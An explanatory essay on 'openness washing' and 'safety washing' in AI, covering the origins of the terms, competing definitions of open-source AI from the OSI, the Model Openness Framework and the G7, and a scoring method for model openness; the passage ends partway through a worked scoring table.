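# Openness washing and safety washing in AI: what the terms mean and how to test the claims

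## What do "openness washing" and "safety washing" mean?

Openness washing means presenting an artificial intelligence (AI) model as more open than its licence, data and documentation justify. For example, a company could be accused of it for calling a model "open source" when the licence forbids commercial use. Safety washing means presenting a model, a research project or a company as safer, or more devoted to safety, than the evidence supports. A company that advertises its safety team but gives the team no say over releases could be accused of this. The terms are also spelled open-washing, openwashing and safetywashing.

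Both terms are modeled on "greenwashing", environmentalists' word for a company misleadingly presenting itself or its products as good for the environment. Adam Scholl proposed the newer term, "safety washing", in *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The post opens with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. By Scholl's account, Chevron spends little on the preserve's upkeep and many millions on television advertisements that present the butterflies as evidence of its environmental stewardship. Scholl took this account from a book with little sympathy for Chevron and warned that it might be misleading, but confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist.

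The example is useful because it has four distinct parts. Viewers value care for nature, which is the label Chevron claims. They cannot easily check that label, because nobody watching television can compare two acres with the rest of an oil company's business. Chevron has something to gain from the label, and Scholl suspects that the company would care less about butterflies if environmental regulation cost it less. Finally, what the label suggests differs from what the company does. Koch and Denner (2025) use an older phrase for this gap, the discrepancy between "green talk and green walk", but note that researchers still define greenwashing in quite different ways.

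The butterflies are real. Scholl makes a similar point about hotel signs that encourage guests to reuse their towels. The signs probably have a mildly positive net effect on the environment, and some of the people who put them up earnestly care. So washing can do some good, and it need not involve a false statement.

Washing can also fail, since a company may exaggerate without persuading anyone. *CSR-Washing is Rare* (Pope and Wæraas, 2015) treats successful washing of a firm's social responsibility record as requiring five conditions at once, and its review of the evidence found many of them highly contingent. In AI, success depends heavily on the audience. When Meta announced its Llama 3 model as open source in April 2024, both Wired and Fortune repeated the label in headlines, as *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) records. Members of r/LocalLLaMA,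 a Reddit forum devoted to open models, are more sceptical. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) found them debating exactly which data, code and licence terms a release lacked, though often they didn't much mind, because hardly any of them could afford to retrain a large model anyway. The study calls for people to be more precise when they allege openness washing. That seems right, and accusers should say who is being misled, because a label that doesn't fool hobbyists may still fool legislators.

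### What goes into a model

Developers make a language model by training it. They start with a program containing a very large set of adjustable numbers, chosen more or less at random, and feed it an enormous collection of text. The program repeatedly guesses the next fragment of text, and the training software measures how wrong each guess was and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the guesses become good enough to produce fluent prose and working computer code. Developers then usually train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples and on people's ratings of its answers, which is called fine-tuning.

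The finished numbers are the model's weights, and the text and examples are its training data. Running the model takes a little more than the weights, so *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as "open-weight" only if the developer also supplies the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into fragments), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run it. None of these shows what the developer trained the model on. A licence is the legal text that sets out what people may do with the files they download.

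Claims about safety rest on different documents. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models for dangerous abilities and acting on the results. A system card is a report the developer publishes with a model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. The framework is roughly a promise, so a reader can compare it with the system card to see whether the developer reports doing what it promised for that model.

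### Openness washing, from software to AI

Michelle Thorne, then active in the open source movement, defined openwashing in 2009 as "to spin a product or company as open, although it is not" (quoted by the Open University). Thorne's example was a Berlin marketing campaign whose terms of use contradicted its slogan, "be open, be free, be Berlin." The same year, Phil Marsosudiro coined "fauxpen" for software that its makers call open source without granting the freedoms the accepted definition requires.

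The education writer Audrey Watters brought the word "openwashing" into wider use with a tweet, which she discussed in Hack Education's *From Open to Justice* (2014). She defined it as trying to look open source and openly licensed in order to sell a product, while still doing business in a proprietary way. She was thinking of Blackboard, which sells a proprietary system for running online courses. Blackboard had bought two firms that supported schools using Moodle, an open source rival, and had declared that this was "no mere dalliance with open source". By 2014, Watters had come to doubt that a stricter definition of "open" would help. The word could mean openly licensed, free of charge, public, editable or open for business, and even people who campaigned for openness could not agree which.

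The term spread from software to neighbouring fields. Brandusescu (2016), in *Openwashing anyone*, applied it to governments that publish data on public contracts without enough detail to show who bid, how the contract was awarded and how the money was spent. Liu, in *Open washing*, a glossary entry for researchers, describes the version in open science, where people seek prestige by claiming openness to look rigorous, and treat data sharing as a formality.

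AI inherited ideas of openness from both open source software, which gives people rights over code, and open science, which lets others see how a result came about. Widder, West and Whittaker (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, found that people who talk of "open" AI often blend the two, and that the word is frequently more aspiration or marketing than technical description. In a later version of the argument, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) add that many claims carry over ideas from software that do not fit AI. Someone with the source code of ordinary software has more or less everything, but someone with a model's weights, and every legal right to change them, may still know next to nothing about how the developer made them.

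Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe how a developer can get credit for openness while keeping its training data private. It releases the model's weights, the part of the system that is hardest to interpret, under an approved open source licence. It then announces the model in a blog post with a table of test scores, which looks scientific but is never peer reviewed. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compare this to fair trade coffee, where they say multinationals adopted the label and diluted its standards. Being seen as open can also have legal value. While the European Union's AI Act was still in draft, they pointed out that it would exempt models under free and open licences from some documentation duties.

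Definitions of openness washing in AI differ mainly in emphasis. In *Towards meaningful open AI*, Liesenfeld (2024) emphasizes what is missing, describing companies that market a system as open without giving meaningful insight into its code, data or architecture. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) emphasizes the audience, describing companies that call their systems open to influence policymakers, regulators and consumers while withholding what those people would need to scrutinize or reuse the systems.

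Liesenfeld (2025), in *BERT*, dates openness washing to Google's 2018 model of that name, which Google called open source and which a very large number of researchers adopted. BERT's makers wrote that they had trained it on English Wikipedia and a collection of novels, and according to Liesenfeld, Google has never given further details of the training data. Because they did name these two sources, the case looks milder than Liesenfeld's phrase "original sin" suggests.

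### Safety washing in a broad and a narrow sense

The field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, was attracting money and attention. Scholl predicted that as it grew, people would gain more by making their projects look more helpful to alignment than they were. The post's only example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good to safety, but admitted to knowing nothing about the company's plans beyond what was on its website.

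Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. One reader replied that "safety-washing" was already a familiar term among people working on AI ethics in 2018. The reader thought most conversations using it had taken place on Twitter and perhaps Slack, which would explain why Scholl's earlier searches of LessWrong and Google found little. This account is plausible, but it rests on one person's memory.

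In January 2023 Lizka Vaintrob published a similar post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and only noticed Scholl's after drafting it. Vaintrob defined safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this is not so. The post is more concrete than Scholl's about how a company might go about it:

- pick whichever approach to safety is convenient and concentrate on that;
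- talk about "safety" while meaning other things the public might want from an AI, such as freedom from bias or hatefulness;
- start or enlarge a safety team and show it off to the press without giving it much power;
- promote the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy.

The last of these fits the definition poorly. A company that ridicules safety concerns is hardly presenting itself as devoted to safety, although it does lower the standard that others hold it to. The other three are recognisable as safety washing, and the safety team most resembles the butterflies, because it is real but the company overstates its importance. Vaintrob also explained why safety washing matters: people lose track of what "safety" means, some go to work for harmful companies by mistake, the public relaxes too early, and a company that can get a reputation for safety with little effort loses its reason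 to do the harder work.

"Safety washing" has since acquired a narrower meaning, from a 2024 study of safety benchmarks (standard tests whose scores developers offer as measures of safety). In this sense, it means reporting a gain in a model's general ability as a gain in its safety. For example, a developer might train a larger model that does better at nearly everything, including a test with "safety" in its name, and then announce progress on safety. The score may be genuine, but it doesn't show that the model is safer. Researchers can do this without realizing it, and without anyone boasting about a company's virtue.

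### Ethics washing, honest mistakes and half-truths

Ethics washing is an older, related term. Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024), in *Digital ethicswashing*, define it as misleading communication that creates an impression of ethical AI with no substantive ethical theory, argument or ethicist behind it. They date its prominence to 2019, when the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU panel that drew up ethical guidelines for AI, harshly criticized the process. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, compares it to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor.

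Ethics washing, openness washing and safety washing differ in what the company claims. A company accused of ethics washing has usually published principles or appointed a board, and a principle such as "we respect human dignity" is so general that hardly any fact could contradict it. "Open source" is a claim about files and a licence, and anyone can read the licence. Safety claims fall somewhere between the two in how easily they can be checked. In practice, companies combine these claims. In *Openness Hype and Open Washing*, a study of thirty public documents from Meta, IBM and OpenAI, Greve (2024) argues that talk about AI now tends to treat being open as the same as being ethical and responsible. But they are different, and establishing that a model is open does not show whether it is safe.

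Some wrong labels are honest mistakes. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a proposal for grading releases, attributes some mislabelling of models to confusion over licences. Open source licences are meant for software, but model weights are data and are better suited to data licences. The paper also cites a count that found no licence on about 65 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Many of the people who uploaded those models were presumably careless or busy.

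Claims that are partly true are harder to judge. In July 2025 the privacy company Proton launched an AI assistant called Lumo and advertised its code as "fully open source". Dingemanse (2025), writing for an index that grades the openness of AI systems, at first judged that nothing about Lumo was open. Proton replied that Lumo is not itself a model but uses open models, which its privacy policy lists. In an update three days after the original post, Dingemanse answered that the only open code was for the mobile and web apps, and compared Proton's claim to calling Windows open source because Microsoft has published the code of one small Windows program. Proton had published neither the standing instructions it gives the models nor its method for choosing which model handles a question. Proton's claim is partly true because the apps' code is open, but a customer who reads that an AI assistant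 is open source will expect to be able to inspect the part that produces the answers.

A true statement becomes washing when it leaves out something that the label would lead people to expect. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts that developers may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of a model, such as privacy or competitive advantage, and asks only that they be precise about what they are sharing. A developer that says "you may download the weights; we are keeping the training data private" misleads nobody, even though it withholds just as much as one that calls the same release "open source".

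### Does washing require an intent to deceive?

The sources disagree about whether washing has to be deliberate, and mostly don't argue for their positions. Watters included marketing purposes in her definition. Brandusescu wrote that governments and organisations may not realise they are contributing to openwashing. Scholl thought that the most central cases involve deception, but that not all cases do.

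Suppose a small company releases a model under a licence that forbids commercial use. The person writing the announcement sees that anyone can download the weights and, in good faith, calls the model open source. A week later an engineer tells the managers about the error. Downloads are going well, the managers are busy with other things, and the announcement stays up for a year.

A definition of washing that requires an intent to deceive is hard to accept. Under that definition, this company may never have washed anything, because the writer believed the words and the managers left the page alone without deciding to fool anyone. Yet a customer who builds a product on the model in month six is as badly off as if the company had lied. The definition would also make most accusations impossible to support, because outsiders can seldom see what managers intended.

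If a mismatch between label and fact is enough to count as washing, the company was washing from the moment it published the announcement, and would have been even if it had corrected the page that afternoon. Anyone can apply this definition by comparing the announcement with the licence. But it also counts honest mistakes as washing, which makes the term a much weaker accusation.

More plausibly, washing begins when a company knows, or has had every chance to know, that its claim overstates the facts, and keeps the claim anyway. On this view, the claim was a mistake in the first week and openness washing for the rest of the year. This fits the idea of washing as a sustained practice, and outsiders can sometimes get the evidence it requires, such as a dated complaint, a reply, or a page that did or did not change. Dingemanse reports, for example, that the French developer Mistral switched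 from "open source" to the more precise "open weights". Accusing a company of setting out to deceive requires further evidence.

This answer works less well for safety. One reader of Scholl's post had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, and came to worry that many people in the field, including the reader, were wrongly convincing themselves that they contributed to safety. These people were sincere but may have been wrong, and no check as simple as reading a licence could have shown them that.

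### Can anyone check a claim about safety?

A commenter on Vaintrob's post objected to the whole idea because of this difficulty. Outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions or look at how it treats its animals, but they can't say objectively that it is doing AI safety wrong, because nobody knows what the correct approach is. The commenter feared that "safety-washing" would be used to attack anyone who favoured a different approach, and pointed to Vaintrob's example of bias. A researcher might think that AI poses serious dangers, find the arguments about human extinction flimsy, and work on preventing harm from existing systems. That researcher is making AI safer in the ordinary sense of the word, but would be accused of safety washing under Vaintrob's list.

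Vaintrob granted much of this and did not want to give people a term to attack others with. Vaintrob was describing a company that finds the safety problem hard, works on bias because it knows how to, and lets the public believe that this work addresses the safety concerns people had. Vaintrob also doubted that the right approach to climate or humane farming is as well understood as the objection implies. The standard for openness is disputed too. Riehle (2024) traces accusations of openwashing in software to a long quarrel over what open source should mean. Some hold that a program is open source only if a community develops and owns it. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) list the complexity of AI systems among the difficulties that arise in defining openness for AI but did not arise for software.

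The objection rules out accusations that amount to "their approach is not mine". But an outsider can still compare a company's claim with what the company said and did, without knowing what adequate safety would be. If a company promises to test every model for its usefulness to bioterrorists before release, an outsider can ask whether it ran the tests without settling whether they are sufficient. Nobody needs a theory of alignment to ask whether a much-advertised safety team has ever had the power to delay a launch. And if the objection is right that nobody knows how to establish that a model is safe, a company that simply declares its model safe is already going beyond the evidence.

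All of this depends on claims that are specific enough to check. In the comments on Scholl's post, one researcher recommended a questionnaire that would require authors who say their paper reduces the risk of catastrophe to explain how. Another predicted that it would produce more safety washing, because people would fill it in the way students fill in ethics forms, just before the deadline and with whatever gets them through. A colleague of the first researcher replied that even a contorted written answer gives critics something definite to attack, unlike a remark to a funder. The colleague's argument is stronger, provided that somebody reads the answers. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse mention a related danger, audit-washing, in which a badly designed audit gives false assurance.

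Accusations of washing can also do harm. Bietti (2020) argued in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* that the backlash against ethics washing had led to a mistaken habit of dismissing ethics altogether as a cover story. Careless charges of safety washing could lead people to dismiss safety research in the same way, including work that is sincere and useful. When a claim is as vague as "safest path to general intelligence", an outsider can fairly say that the company has not supported it, but calling it false would require knowledge that, as Scholl conceded, the critic may not have.

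## What must a developer release for an AI model to count as open?

For ordinary software, a claim of openness is easy to check. A program is open source if its makers publish the source code (the text that programmers write) under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, maintains the definition that most of the industry follows and a list of licences that meet it. To check a claim, a reader can find the code and its licence, then see whether the licence is on the list.

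The software definition also requires source code to be the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify the program. It isn't obvious what that form is for an AI model. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts models with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. People wrote the kernel's code, and anyone can read it and reliably rebuild the working program from it. Nobody writes a model's behaviour this way, so if a model gives bad advice about a medicine, there is no faulty line for an engineer to find and correct.

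Neither a model's weights nor its training data closely matches what "source" means for software. Weights resemble a compiled program, the unreadable version that a computer runs, because training produces them from something else. But people often modify weights by fine-tuning them, while programmers rarely edit compiled programs. Training data is more like source code, since much of the model's behaviour comes from it, but developers seldom change a finished model by retraining it from scratch, because they would have to pay for the whole training run again. An approved licence on one published file is therefore much weaker evidence of openness for a model than for software, and somebody has to decide which other files belong in the release.

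### What each component lets an outsider do

An outsider can run a model if the developer releases its weights and deployment code (the code needed to run them). According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), users can then run the model on their own machines and pay only for hardware and electricity, or choose a company to host it. They can also fine-tune it on their own data without losing control of that data. A business that wants a cheap model to sort its email may need nothing more than the weights and deployment code.

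Studying a model takes more than its weights. If a model does very well on a published exam, it may be good at the subject, or the exam and its answers may have been in its training data. Researchers can search the training data for the questions if the developer releases it, but with only the weights they have to rely on indirect tests.

Training code shows how the developer filtered the data and which settings it used, and it lets outsiders apply the same method to their own data. The developer's test code and test questions let outsiders rerun the tests and see whether they get the same scores. Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, help show when the model learned something. The OSI gives the example of a study of Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. The researchers used the full dataset and the checkpoints to insert new information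 into the training data and observe the model memorise and forget it.

Rebuilding a model requires nearly all of these components and a lot of computing power. Even then, the copy may not match the original, since developers have trouble replicating their own training runs.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The OSI published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) in October 2024, after consulting more than 100 participants from 27 countries, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). It carries over four freedoms from software. Anyone must be able to:

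- use the system for any purpose without asking permission;
- study how it works and inspect its components;
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
- share it, with or without modifications, for any purpose.

To make these freedoms usable, the developer has to release the parameters (the weights and other settings) and the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data. The code needs an OSI-approved licence. The OSI asks only for approved "terms" for the parameters, because it is not yet clear whether copyright covers weights.

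The developer must also supply "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must fully describe all the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or available from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get it.

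The same requirements apply to anything offered as "open source weights". A developer that puts an approved licence on its weights but keeps its training code private does not meet the definition, even if it claims the label only for the weights. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Olmo and four others passed, while Meta's Llama 2 was among those that failed. According to the OSI's policy analyst in Joomla Community Magazine's *The Future of Open Source AI*, Meta's position is that there is no single definition of open source AI.

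The OSI's standard is unclear about whether developers must release training data that they can freely share. In its FAQ, the OSI says such data "must be shared", but the definition itself requires only descriptions and listings. A developer that owns its training text outright might conclude from the definition that a good description is enough.

### The three classes of the Model Openness Framework

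*The Model Openness Framework* distinguishes openness, which concerns the licence on each component, from completeness, which concerns how many of the components the developer has released. People often use the word "open" for both. The framework lists seventeen components, a few of them optional, and sorts them into three classes, of which Class I is the most complete.

- **Class III, Open Model:** the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, test results, and short summaries of the model and its data. Outsiders can use, modify and redistribute the model, but they can't confirm everything the developer claims about it.
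- **Class II, Open Tooling:** all of that, plus the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data. Outsiders can now check the developer's scores and look for bugs.
- **Class I, Open Science:** all of that, plus the training data, the code that prepared it, a full research paper and the intermediate checkpoints.

If a required component has a restrictive licence, the release cannot qualify for any class that requires that component. BLOOM, a model built by an international research collaboration, counts only as "source-available" because its licence limits what people may do with it. The framework's rules are looser for training data, which Class I allows under any licence or none.

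A release can count as open under the framework but not under the OSI's definition, because Class III requires no training code. According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, DeepSeek R1 received a Class III rating in January 2025 even though its training data had not been released. A company with that rating could truthfully advertise its model as an "Open Model", and many customers would take that to mean open source.

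### The G7's four tiers

The digital ministers of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, approved a nonbinding "vision" of AI openness in Paris on 29 May 2026. Open Source Initiative staff spent three months helping to draft it. The ministers define four tiers of openness based on five elements: use restrictions, weights, deployment code, training code and training data. The release is free of charge in every tier.

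| Tier | Weights and deployment code | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open source AI with open data | Released | Released | Released in full | Open source |
| Open source AI | Released | Released | Released, except where sharing is legally or technically impossible; a detailed description replaces the missing part | Open source |
| Open weights AI | Released | Not required | Not required | Open source |
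| Weights available AI | Released | Not required | Not required | Restricts use, for example by purpose, by country or for commercial users |

The bottom two tiers involve the same files and differ only in the licence. In everyday speech, "open weights" covers both. A model whose licence excludes some commercial users is therefore open-weight in the everyday sense but not in the G7's.

The ministers are stricter than the OSI about training data. According to the OSI itself, they let a developer withhold data only when sharing it is legally or technically impossible, not to keep a commercial advantage. The word "impossible" may cause disputes. A developer that trained on other people's copyrighted books may be legally unable to republish them and so qualify for the exception, while one that paid for its own text would not, which rewards the less careful developer. The glossary also mistakenly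 says that the description of withheld data "must should include" certain details, so a legislator who borrows the wording will have to choose between "must" and "should".

The most useful part of the document may be its minimum rule for labels. Anyone who describes an AI as open should state which components are available and whether restrictions apply, rather than "implying a greater degree of openness than what is actually offered". The ministers name open washing as a practice to avoid. People can follow this rule even though they disagree about what "open source AI" means.

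The ministers also declare that openness is "not binary", whereas Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's director, had insisted in 2025 that open source is a threshold a system either meets or fails. These positions are compatible because releases can differ in how open they are and still either meet the threshold or fail it, just as exam marks vary but each is a pass or a fail. OpenForum Europe, a Brussels think tank that supports the OSI's definition, fears that blurring the yes-or-no answer would disrupt how developers build on one another's work.

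Hardly any prominent model reaches the top two tiers. The analyst firm RedMonk, in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, sorted forty models with downloadable weights and placed half in "weights available", half in "open weights" and none higher. RedMonk left out Olmo and Pythia, which come with data and code, because they weren't competitive with the others. It concludes that the G7 has in effect retired "open source AI" in favour of "open weights", and welcomes the change because companies can now get some of the credit for openness without damaging the older term. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, objects that "open-weight" benefits from the good reputation of open source while offering few of its advantages. The objection has some merit, but "open weights" at least names what the developer has released, which gives customers who want to know about the data a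 reason to ask.

### Is a model open source if its training data stays private?

The OSI's definition drew criticism almost as soon as it appeared. FOSS Force (2025) lists complaints that it did not require open training data, that "open source" should not apply to AI at all, and that applying the term to AI would dilute it until it was useless. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open source for software, was among those still unpersuaded a year later.

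Advocates of requiring training data argue that the freedoms to study and modify a model are worth little without it, because the model's weights encode statistical patterns drawn from that data. Nor can anyone independently reproduce the model without the data. *The Missing Third Leg*, a post on the OSI's own forum shortly before the definition came out, argued that the draft fully protected none of the four freedoms and partly protected only two, use and sharing. If that is right, the definition encourages openness washing, because a developer could withhold the most revealing part of a model and still receive the approved label.

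The OSI replies that a strict rule would exclude models that ought to exist. Patients may let a hospital train a model on their records but not publish them. European copyright law lets developers train on some copyrighted works but not redistribute them. A work in the public domain in one country may be protected in another, and laws and customs that protect Indigenous knowledge often don't fit open licensing. Very large datasets also tend to contain some copyrighted material by accident, and the OSI doesn't think a model should lose its open status over a stray page. Under a strict rule, open source AI would include only models trained on fully open data, which the OSI expects to be a tiny niche.

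It adds that modifying a model doesn't require the training data in the way that modifying software requires the source code. During the drafting, volunteers who analysed existing systems judged that the code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying them than the data itself.

The OSI's best case for letting developers withhold private training data is a hospital. Suppose one hospital trains a model to read scans and releases the weights, all the code and a precise account of which patients it included and how doctors labelled the images. A second hospital can build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients, run the code and get a model suited to them. It would be harsh to call the first hospital's release fake openness because it kept its patients' scans private.

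The definition lets developers use data they do not share, but they must still describe all of it. Critics sometimes overlook this second requirement. A company that reveals only that it used "publicly available text from the web" does not meet it. Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, says in ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024) that the requirement goes further than what many supposedly open source models do.

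Still, for some purposes a description of the training data is a poor substitute for the data itself. The OSI credits the Olmo study of memorising and forgetting to Olmo's being open source AI. But that study used the full training dataset and the checkpoints, while the OSI's definition allows developers to withhold some data and mentions checkpoints only as something a release might include. The OSI also hopes the definition will help later developers check for data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a training set, but it is hard to see how anyone could find those examples by reading a description of the set. Outsiders also have little chance of noticing when a description is wrong, whether through carelessness or dishonesty.

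The OSI gives good reasons for withholding data, but they are weaker reasons for using the same label whether or not the data is released. The first hospital is right to protect its patients, but outside researchers still can't study its model as fully as they can study Olmo. Giving the two kinds of release different names, as the G7 does, addresses most of the critics' complaint without excluding the hospital. The remaining dispute is whether the hospital's tier should be called "open source" at all. The G7's minimum rule would in any case require the hospital to state that the scans are missing, and it is hard to accuse a hospital that has disclosed this of openness washing.

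### Where the definition stood in late 2026

The OSI has always described version 1.0 of its definition as a starting point. In February 2025 it told its affiliates that it would collect the main objections that year, work through them in 2026 and publish an updated version by the last quarter of 2026.

The update had not appeared by early December 2026. The menu above the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026), a post dated 1 December, still listed version 1.0. The organisation was still gathering opinions through a series of invited discussions about the definition's future. It held the first in Raleigh, North Carolina, in October and scheduled another for Barcelona six days later. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), the discussions follow the Chatham House Rule, so participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it.

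Duane O'Brien, Maffulli's successor, wrote in the Open Source Initiative's *Linux's 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier* (2026) that the organisation needs to find out whether the licences and procedures it has used for software will work for models at all, and that doing so will be "messy". The organisation had encouraged the Linux Foundation, another open source nonprofit, to submit OpenMDW, a licence written for models, for review. *The Model Openness Framework* warns that a developer who puts a software licence on weights might conceivably let them spread widely and then start charging royalties, though no court has tested this.

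### Does full openness shift power?

Widder, West and Whittaker argue in *Open (For Business)* that even if a developer released everything, including the data, under approved licences, this would do little to change who holds power over AI. One reason they give, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, is that AI relies on expensive, specialised resources that a few large technology companies hold. Anyone can download instructions for training a large model, but very few people have the resources to follow them. In software, by contrast, a student with a laptop could build a rival product.

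*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, which Widder co-wrote, adds that whoever controls the common tools also influences what others build. Its example is PyTorch, a widely used set of programs for building models, whose owners can shape the designs and methods that researchers adopt by default. Large companies may also gain power by releasing models, because outsiders then improve the company's technology without pay. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that the more people use Llama, "the more the flywheel will spin for making Llama better" (quoted in Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, 2025).

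Some facts are less favourable to Widder, West and Whittaker's argument. Linåker and colleagues note that Meta has since donated PyTorch to the Linux Foundation, and that more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries built BLOOM with subsidised time on a French public supercomputer. Other governments have begun to offer computing too. BLOOM arguably supports the argument, since its volunteers needed a state's supercomputer. But it also means that governments can reduce the concentration of computing, and fully open releases become more valuable wherever they do.

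The argument also applies much better to making models than to using them. Most organisations will never train a large model from scratch. They want to run one cheaply, adapt it and avoid depending on a single supplier, and downloadable weights let them do that. A company that sells access to a closed model can raise the price or withdraw the model, but a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. Releasing weights therefore does shift power to users, though less than the word "democratise" suggests. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) attributes the success of open models partly to this wish for control.

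A company that releases all its model's data, code and weights under approved licences is telling the truth when it calls the model open, however many data centres it owns. But it goes beyond the evidence if it also claims that the release has given everyone the power to build AI.

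## How is the openness of a model measured?

Under a definition such as the Open Source Initiative's, a model is either open source or not. Hardly any well-known models qualify, so the definition is little help to someone choosing between two that don't, when one comes with its training code and the other with weights alone. To compare such models, researchers have built scoring systems that record how much of a model its developer has released.

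Liesenfeld and Dingemanse published one way to measure openness in 2024, and others have since adapted it. They start from the idea that openness has many parts, each of which comes in degrees. In a later post, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) say openness is more like press freedom than like temperature. No instrument measures press freedom, so people who rank countries by it must judge several things separately and then combine them.

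### The fourteen dimensions

The method covers fourteen dimensions in three groups. Some dimensions distinguish the base model, which comes out of the first and largest round of training, from the fine-tuned model that people talk to.

- Availability: the training code, the base model's training data, the base model's weights, the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuned weights.
- Documentation: notes explaining the code, a description of the architecture and training set-up, a preprint (a paper that has not been through peer review), a peer-reviewed paper, a model card (a standard summary of a model) and a datasheet (the equivalent for a dataset).
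- Access and licensing: an installable software package, an API (a connection that lets other programs use the model over the internet) and the licence.

An assessor rates each dimension as open (1 point), partial (0.5) or closed (0) and adds up the scores. Written criteria define the three levels. For example, a peer-reviewed paper earns the full point only if it covers the data, the training and the fine-tuning, and half a point if it covers some of these. If a system has several licences, the assessor goes by the most restrictive one.

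Anyone can propose a mark, but they must link to public evidence for it, and an expert reviews the proposal before it goes online. Only material from the model's makers counts. A developer that has documented its data thoroughly but not published the documentation gets no credit for it, which seems right for a measure of openness.

### BloomZ and Llama 2

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse demonstrate the method on BloomZ, a chat model from the research collaboration that built BLOOM, and Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. Both makers called their models open source.

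BloomZ's makers published the code for training, fine-tuning and running the model, whereas Meta shared only scripts for running Llama 2. The BloomZ team described its training data in great detail and named the public collection of prompts it used for fine-tuning. Meta said it trained Llama 2 on a new mix of publicly available data that included none from its own products. It also fine-tuned the model on more than a million human judgements about which of two answers was better, but did not release them. Anyone could download BloomZ's weights, but Llama 2's users had to fill in a form first.

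The documentation differed just as much. BloomZ had a datasheet and several peer-reviewed papers, including one that estimated the carbon footprint of training. Llama 2 had a single preprint from Meta, a thin model card and no datasheet. The two were closest on access, since neither came as an installable package and both licences prohibited some harmful uses.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse conclude that only BloomZ has a substantial claim to be open source. Their comparison supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that BloomZ is far more open than Llama 2, because BloomZ's licence restricts what people can use the model for, which open source licences don't do.

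### The 2024 survey

The full survey covered 40 text generators and 6 image generators that their makers described as open, and included OpenAI's ChatGPT and DALL-E as closed models for comparison. OLMo Instruct, BloomZ and AmberChat scored close to the maximum. For roughly the bottom third of the text generators, the makers had released little besides the weights, and some of these models scored barely higher than ChatGPT. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere were in the lower ranks.

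Most models in the bottom half came with only a generic description of their training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say the companies obviously worded these descriptions to evade legal scrutiny. They may well be right, but the marks reflect only what a company disclosed, not its motives.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse use the term "release by blogpost" for announcing an open model in a blog post with test scores but no peer-reviewed paper. The makers of Falcon, Yi, Qwen and Mistral's models all used the words "open source" in such announcements. Because the company chooses both the tests and the models it compares itself with, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse call the practice "little more than pseudoscience". That is too harsh for a model with downloadable weights, since outsiders can rerun the tests, although they can't easily rule out that the company trained the model on the questions.

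Image generators don't usually go through the same kind of fine-tuning, so two other dimensions replaced the fine-tuning ones: watermarking, which hides a signal in each picture to identify it as synthetic, and filters on what users may ask for. Developers earn these points for disclosing what they do, so a model with no watermark can get the full point if its makers say so. Stable Diffusion was by far the most open of the six. Because its training data was open, outside researchers had also been able to audit it, and they found legal problems and deeply troubling images. A high score therefore means that outsiders have a chance to find out whether a model and its data are good, but doesn't guarantee that they are.

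The survey is weakest on training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse admit that they were "only scraping the surface", because datasets are huge, developers combine and edit them in ways that are hard to trace, and even the most open developers tended to describe their data rather than share it directly.

### How the scoring rule changes the verdict

Suppose a company releases the base and fine-tuned weights of a chat model under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. It adds a short model card on how to run the model, and publishes nothing else. An assessor gives it two full points for the weights, half a point for the model card, and half a point for the licence, which covers only part of the system. The total is 3 out of 14. (Read literally, the 2024 criteria give full credit for base weights only if the training procedure is open too, which would make it 2.5.)

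Whether this model counts as open depends on what the assessor does with the marks.

| Rule | Working | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All dimensions count equally | 3 ÷ 14 | 21 per cent |
| The two training data dimensions count double | 3 ÷ 16 | 19 per cent |
| The two weights dimensions count double | 5 ÷ 16 | 31 per cent |
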